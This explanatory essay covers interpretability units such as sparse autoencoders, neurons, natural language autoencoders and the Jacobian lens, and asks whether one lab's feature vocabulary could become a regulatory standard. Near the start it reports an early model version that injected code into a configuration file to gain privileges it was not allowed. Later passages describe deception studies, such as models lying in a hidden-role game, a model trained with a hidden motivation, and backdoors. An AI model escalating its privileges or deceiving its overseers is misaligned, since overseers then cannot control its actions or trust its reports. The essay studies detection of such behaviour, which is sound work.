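# Reference representations in AI interpretability and the risk that one lab's ontology becomes the standard

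## What is a reference representation, and why would a regulator want one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces thousands of these numbers for every word it reads, and nobody designed them to have individual meanings. Researchers therefore divide the numbers into units, which they name and group. A particular choice of units, names and groupings is an ontology. A reference representation is a model, a set of units or a vocabulary that other people use as the common basis for describing and comparing models.

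AI developers already report findings in these terms. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes an episode in which an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. The model found a way to inject code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and it wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. As the model wrote the line that activated the exploit, an internal unit that Anthropic associates with concealed or deceptive actions became active.

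Suppose an outside auditor reports that a model's "deception" feature fired. A regulator has to decide what that implies, since the model may have been deceiving someone or only processing the idea of deception. If the report on a second firm's model mentions no such feature, that model may be more honest, or its auditors may have used a different tool.

The labs' instruments differ. Anthropic's monitoring began with a predefined list of concepts and flagged a transcript when the peak activity of a matching feature reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a procedure that starts by comparing a model before and after a problematic round of extra training, and picks out the features whose activity differs most. This procedure has no equivalent of Anthropic's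 percentile.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At every point in the stack, it holds a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The main list, which each layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. A hook point is a named place where a tool can read or change activations, such as the residual stream halfway up the stack.

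Each layer also contains a block of simple units called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each hidden unit in that block is a neuron. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to name, even though they are an obvious choice because they are parts of the model itself. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

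Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. They also describe superposition, the hypothesis that has guided much of the work since. The hypothesis is that a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations by giving each concept its own direction, as long as only a few concepts are present at any moment. A direction is a fixed mixture of the numbers in an activation, such as "two parts of the first, one part of the seventh". A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept.

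### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The "deception" feature in the Anthropic case came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few features from a long list. The full list that an SAE learns for one place in one model is a feature dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and the version below follows that paper with slightly simplified notation.

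The encoder comes first. It takes an activation $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, and computes a value for each of $F$ features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $i$ runs from 1 to $F$, and $e_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for feature $i$. The product $e_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The function ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature either stays at zero or fires with a positive strength. The $F$ values together form the sparse code, called sparse because training pushes nearly all of them to zero.

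The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In this sum $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, again a list of $D$ numbers, $c$ is a learned constant list, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\right]$$

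$\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over all the activations in the training data, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features fire or as they fire more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The factor $\|d_i\|$ stops the network from shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing anything else. These details vary between papers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) omits that factor, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats ReLU as one option among several.

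Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features fired on a typical token, so a short list of active features replaces an unreadable list of numbers. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations and lost the rest. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

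Whoever trains the SAE chooses $F$, $\lambda$, the hook point and the training text. Templeton and colleagues worked at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, while Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview was about two thirds of the way through the model. There is no accepted way to measure which choices are best. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked a gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality and used the training loss instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a low loss does not by itself make features interpretable.

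Activations can also be made readable without SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another copy to turn the text back into the activation, with no fixed list of features in between.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces millions of numbered features with no names. To name them, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. They then ask another AI model what those passages have in common, and its short answer becomes the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues compared these labels to a helpful "variable name", which is about right, because a label usually describes its feature but may not, just as a variable called `total` usually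 holds a total but doesn't have to.

A feature may fire when the concept in its label is absent, or fail to fire when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues checked for the first kind of failure in four hand-picked features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations of each. Strong activations matched the label well and weak ones less well. The researchers found the second kind of failure much harder to measure rigorously. That difficulty matters to a regulator because a report that "no deception features fired" is reassuring only if such features reliably fire during deception.

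Some evidence suggests that they do not. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 language models into a party game in which the model held a secret role and could win by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. The researchers then examined such lies using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly did not activate, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. An auditor who searched the labels for "deception" would therefore have missed most of the lies. The samples were small (between 2 and 30 games per model), and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

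The choice of example passages can also change the label. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which human annotators interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

Even a feature with an accurate label can fire for different reasons. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and power-seeking, warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. In its monitoring, Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. In another test, researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" while the model was searching for credentials it had not been given, and the model often refused to continue. Anthropic thinks such features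 carry a negative connotation as well as the idea of the act, so they might fire strongly either when the model misbehaves or when it is reluctant to.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Labels aside, the units themselves may not be the only ones that fit. Suppose each of a model's activations is two numbers, and six passages, each mentioning a different colour, produce activations evenly spaced around a circle. One dictionary has features for red, green and blue, the primary colours of a screen, and another has features for cyan, magenta and yellow, the primary colours of a printer. Each feature's direction is the activation for the colour it is named after.

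| Colour in the passage | Activation | Features used, first dictionary | Features used, second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | red | yellow + magenta |
| Yellow | (0.5, 0.87) | red + green | yellow |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | green | yellow + cyan |
| Cyan | (−1, 0) | green + blue | cyan |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | blue | cyan + magenta |
| Magenta | (0.5, −0.87) | red + blue | magenta |

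Every feature in the table fires with strength 1, and the sums come out exactly. Red plus green, for instance, is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is yellow. Both dictionaries reconstruct all six activations without error. Both use one feature for three of the colours and two for the other three, so the penalty terms add up to 9λ either way. The loss gives no reason to prefer one over the other. (The one-step encoder of a real SAE could only approximate these codes, but by symmetry its errors would be the same for both: half a turn of the circle swaps the two dictionaries.)

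The model has a "yellow" feature under the second dictionary but not under the first, although both preserve exactly the same information. A regulator would face the same problem with "deception". One auditor's dictionary might have a single deception feature where another's has separate features for concealment and the pursuit of advantage that fire together. Their reports would conflict even though the auditors agreed on the facts about the model.

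A related problem arises when two concepts always appear together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no reconstruction-based training objective can then reliably separate them without extra assumptions. None of this shows how often real dictionaries diverge, though Sharkey and colleagues report that the features an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it.

### What there is to standardise

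The economist Farrell describes compatibility standards as design rules that help products work together, like the thread size of nuts and bolts. In interpretability there are four layers at which people could agree on such rules:

1. Access: the names of hook points, and the file formats for activations and dictionaries. Agreement here lets one tool plug into many models and settles nothing about what the tool will find.
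2. Units: the dictionary itself, or the recipe for training one.
3. Names: the labels, and the procedure that produces them.
4. Risk categories: groups built on the names. Anthropic's list of concepts to monitor included reward hacking (gaming the measure of success in training), deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and someone had to decide which features belonged under each.

Two auditors could agree on one layer and still differ on the next. They could read the same hook point in the same file format but train different dictionaries, or share a dictionary but label its features differently. An error can also affect one layer but not another. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and found that overall patterns of feature activity, ignoring the labels, separated the replies that went along with the trade from the refusals.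 The features in their work may therefore have carried useful information, and the labels may have been at fault. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and models.

Standards also arise in different ways. A de facto standard holds because most people use it, with no official decision. A committee standard is a text that companies and other interested parties negotiate, usually in a standards body. Governments can also impose a standard by law. These routes can combine. In the European Union, a harmonised standard starts as a committee's text, and once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

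The layers can become standard in different ways. A legislature might include "deception" in a list of risks that developers must test for and leave the measurement to auditors, who might all use the same dictionary because it is free and well documented. The risk category would then have legal force, but the units and names used to measure it would be a de facto standard that no public body had examined.

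### What a regulator would gain

Officials have a growing reason to look inside models. Developers commonly oversee an AI agent by having a second model read its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening. If the written reasoning becomes less reliable, evidence from activations becomes more valuable, and so does a common way of expressing that evidence.

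The first benefit would be a consistent way to compare one company's results with another's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outside auditors could check the most advanced AI systems, reports that third-party assessments mostly take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist. Features are hard to compare because a dictionary is specific to one place in one model. Two firms' models generally have activations of different lengths, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other, so a regulator can't simply run firm A's dictionary on firm B's model. A common reference across firms would have to be a shared vocabulary, a shared training recipe, or a single well-studied model to which researchers map the features of all the others.

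Repeatability is easier to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* says a second auditor or an oversight body should be able to reproduce an audit's approach and verify its results, and it suggests tracking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. With a fixed dictionary, fixed labels and a fixed threshold, two auditors of the same model should get the same reading. This agreement is useful even if the reading is hard to interpret, but it would not make the label correct, because a mislabelled feature gives the same wrong answer every time.

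Downloading a finished dictionary also saves auditors, and public agencies with small computing budgets, the expense of training one. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the part of the model it describes, which makes training one for every layer of a large model expensive. The saving is greatest for models that already have published dictionaries, which gives auditors a practical reason to work with those models and the dictionary supplier's units, whether or not they are the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for common criteria and a common process, but insists that auditors remain free to choose their own methods and metrics, and warns that standardisation should not "lock in immature practices".

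## Have researchers agreed on the basic units of a model?

Researchers have not agreed on the basic units of a model. They began with neurons and moved to the features of sparse autoencoders in about 2023. In 2026 they published two ways of turning activations directly into words, and several groups went back to neurons. Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Every later result depends on the choice of units. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that if researchers make wrong assumptions about a network's basic units, their analyses "will be doomed".

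### Why the field left neurons

In early image models, many neurons seemed to match recognisable things. Then researchers found polysemantic neurons, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

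Superposition seemed to explain why. A list of $D$ numbers has room for only $D$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. Suppose a model gives concept $i$ a direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i$, and the activation $x$ is the sum of all the $f_i d_i$. Multiplying the activation by $d_j$ then gives a reading for concept $j$:

$$d_j \cdot x = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

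The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. It stays small as long as few concepts are present, so that most $f_i$ are zero, and the directions are nearly at right angles, so that each $d_i \cdot d_j$ is close to zero. But with more directions than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several concepts, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions.

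*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) also notes two practical problems, that a list of neurons came with no stated threshold and that readings did not carry over from one study to the next. It describes two advantages that researchers gave up when they moved away from neurons. Neurons can be read directly, without a second trained network, and a researcher can remove them to test what they do.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and that SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways neurons could become polysemantic. The simplest is that the model's directions are at exact right angles but do not line up with its neurons. With two neurons and two concepts, the directions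 could be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a ground truth, researchers can't tell whether an SAE's features are real units of computation or artefacts of the method. It therefore trains a language model whose neurons are readable from the start. This model is a good test bed, but it doesn't help regulators with the models that companies already sell.

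### Turning activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, use two copies of a model to turn an activation into text and back. The verbaliser $V$ writes a passage $z$ about an activation $x$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild $x$ from the text alone. Training makes the reconstruction error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(x)}\left[\,\|x - R(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

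This is the first term of the SAE loss, with a passage of text in place of the sparse code. The trained NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents, so the two copies could lower the error with a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text. They then trained the verbaliser to produce those summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting. The summaries were written in short paragraphs with topic headings, and that style persisted through the rest of the training.

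An NLA therefore has no fixed vocabulary, but how another model summarises shapes its descriptions, and other tools can come to depend on that style. Ten days after the release, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) described using NLAs to score the labels of SAE features. The scoring worked slightly better with only the last paragraph of each explanation, because these particular NLAs happened to write three paragraphs and put the current token in the last one. Lin and Chanin call the method "extremely hacky".

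There is some evidence that the explanations describe things the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA text at that point mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet differently, usually with "mouse" or "house".

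The method has also helped with auditing. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a game in which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with an NLA identified the motivation only 12% to 15% of the time, but auditors with other interpretability tools did so less than 3% of the time.

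NLA explanations can also contain made-up details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quote from a text that did not contain it. An auditor can catch that error by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's unspoken reasoning in the same way. Barez and colleagues cite two studies that give more reasons for caution about activation-reading tools in general. In the first, AI agents using such tools predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than they could by reading the transcript. The second showed that a system can pass the standard tests for these tools without access to the model's internals, so a high score does not prove that a tool reads anything inside the model.

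The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its words from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced it. The method measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the residual stream at the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

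Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 prompts. A researcher multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. Without the averaging, the scores would mix that general tendency with effects specific to one context.

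Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction and serves as that direction's label, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary or ask another model for labels. When researchers tested models for misbehaviour, tokens such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readout although the model had not mentioned being in a test. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared. An auditor would still have to decide what such a word implies, since "fake" might also appear in a conversation about counterfeit handbags.

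The basic method has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The vocabulary also has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so many different sums of J-lens directions can produce the same activation. The researchers consider only sums of a few directions, and describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

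SAEs and the J-lens both attach a concept to a direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against taking this for granted. He trained a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two directions that each produced one task, but whose sum produced an unrelated one. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should have strengthened that concept. Hewitt set out to find such counterexamples, so his experiments don't show how common they are among the directions that interpretability tools report. Still, an auditor who names a direction should say at which strengths tests have supported that name.

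### The case for neurons

The newer work on neurons starts from what a neuron adds to the model. Leaving out a constant, the output of an MLP block is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$$

where $a_j(x)$ is how strongly neuron $j$ fires and $w_j$ is a fixed direction that it adds to the residual stream. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, except that the $w_j$ are part of the model. The neurons are also more than one arbitrary coordinate system among many. A researcher could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. That doesn't work inside an MLP block, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In many current models $a_j$ can be negative, in which case the neuron adds the opposite of $w_j$, so some researchers describe the two signs, or poles, separately.

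Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The researchers looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. Their measure $m$ was the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average value and computed

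$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. For each of four sentence patterns, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others.

For choosing the right verb form, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, so the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse, partly because they looked at the block's output, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Looking at individual neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's effect removed the remaining difference. Choosing a verb form is much simpler than deception.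 The researchers also found small groups of neurons for the steps of a harder question, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state capital, and could change the answer by adjusting them.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata makes the much broader claim that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence came from his own work with Chris Olah. In 2019, they found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the model were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

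For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges how much these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter rater could count two.

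A companion paper from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, gives more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss (the error in its predictions) rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which used its output, and found that most neurons had a single role or one overwhelmingly more important than the rest.

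They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The second result is more impressive, because random text is an easy contrast. An auditor usually needs to distinguish closer cases, such as a model that is lying from one that is reading about lies. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and add that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept.

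In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show that how simple a neuron looks can depend on whether it is judged by its input or its output. Both work at Anthropic (Shone through its Fellows Program), and they used the J-lens to read what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the writer of the fourth Gospel. The text that makes this neuron fire mixes computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same simple one in both cases. An existing automated label, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention John.

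Shone and Dunlap found that, by this output measure, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

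The practical tests in their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), may matter more to a regulator. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on their descriptions, top passages and J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already knows what to look for and has examples of it would therefore probably do better to train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) leaves a model with the same neurons in the same places, Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. This helped an auditor find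 behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden, including backdoors (bad behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off).

### Do the results hold for other models and texts?

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. In a study published on the forum LessWrong on 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if their loss was to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Seventeen were dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

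| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one clear function. But with so many neurons, a complete account of even one token would be far too long for a person to read. The neurons average about 4,600 per layer across the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, whereas Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at the one layer they covered. The comparison favours the SAEs, because their reconstructions lost up to a third of the variance. An auditor would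 have to pick out the neurons that matter for a given question, as Arora and colleagues did for grammar, or have another AI model summarise them.

The 92.2% figure also looks less striking when the count includes the one expert in Goodfire's model that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. On that count, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although 12% would have been enough to stay within the same loss. They also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% claim.

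The choice of text may also matter. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests trying jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), system prompts, gibberish, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The post contains no experiments, so it isn't evidence that neuron descriptions fail on such text. But a regulator would want the descriptions to work on jailbreaks and in unfamiliar situations, and good results on ordinary documents don't show that they would.

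### What neurons would and would not standardise

Whoever trains an SAE shapes the units it produces. If neurons turn out to be good enough units, tool suppliers would no longer have that influence, because the neurons are fixed once the developer has trained the model. Any two auditors with access to the weights will find the same ones.

The auditors could still disagree about what to call the neurons. They would have to decide whether to name a neuron after what makes it fire or after what it adds, how weak an activation to count, and which AI model should write the descriptions. For example, the creators of the *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, raised and then lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and asked the model "Who are you?". When they raised one neuron's activation, the model replied that it was a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5,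 a model from a different company, Anthropic, then sorted the replies into categories and wrote the names and descriptions. No human has checked them, according to the site.

Neurons are also not a common unit across models. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so shuffling them along with their weights would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A neuron's number therefore means nothing outside its own model and the versions fine-tuned from it. Matching neurons by what they do might work in some cases, but a second model may not have a counterpart for each one. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models, but less for the stronger idea that models converge on the same internal representations. They report that the similarity measures behind the stronger idea have proved fragile.

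An auditor could use neurons to compare a model with its own earlier version, but a regulator comparing two companies' models would mostly be comparing the labels given to neurons. The J-lens would help somewhat because the vocabularies of two language models share many words, but it would limit the comparison to concepts that are single tokens in both.

The field may not settle on neurons either. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a good unit should explain a model's activity accurately and stay clear across different texts. It finds that neurons and learned features each fall short, and proposes a new unit, the "atom". If a regulator had written SAE features into a rule in 2024, the rule would have predated NLAs, the J-lens and most of the evidence for neurons.

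## Do separately built dictionaries find the same concepts?

Separately built dictionaries find some of the same concepts. When researchers train two SAEs on the same model and the same text, the share of features that appear in both dictionaries has ranged from about 3% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the rule for counting a match. Dictionaries for different models are harder to compare, although some concepts seem to appear in more than one model.

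### How to match two dictionaries

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 512 in one dictionary has no special connection to feature 512 in another. Researchers pair features by comparing their decoder directions, usually with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction from the first dictionary and $d'_j$ one from the second. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

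In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. That is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

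A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features share the same neighbour. Paulo and Belrose found that this made little difference. Still, a percentage of matched features is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the fraction of features with a neighbour above 0.7, and the stricter count that also requires the encoders to agree.

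In the colour example from the first section, the nearest neighbours of "red" in the other dictionary are "yellow" and "magenta". Both are 60 degrees away, so their similarity to "red" is 0.5. Every other feature is just as far from its nearest neighbours, so the procedure finds no matches, although the two dictionaries are equally accurate. A low match rate can therefore mean that one dictionary lacks something, or that the two divide the same information differently.

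### The same model with a different random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features matched between SAEs with 131,000 features each. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% matched between SAEs with about 33,000 features each. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

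Many of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature fired. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary fired on short groups of characters inside longer words.

Part of the instability comes from the type of SAE. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token, setting the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than penalty-based ones, and earlier studies of smaller, penalty-based dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token also lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

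Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a full list of the features a model uses. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Stability is hard to measure afterwards from someone else's published dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly reflect that shared seed.

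### Larger dictionaries do not settle the matter

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested whether SAEs approach such a set as they get larger, mainly using dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features.

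"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method it calls SAE stitching. If the smaller dictionary already covers what the new feature represents, the reconstruction gets worse because the same information is now included twice. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The paper found features that the smaller dictionary was missing at each of the four size increases it examined between 768 and 12,288 features.

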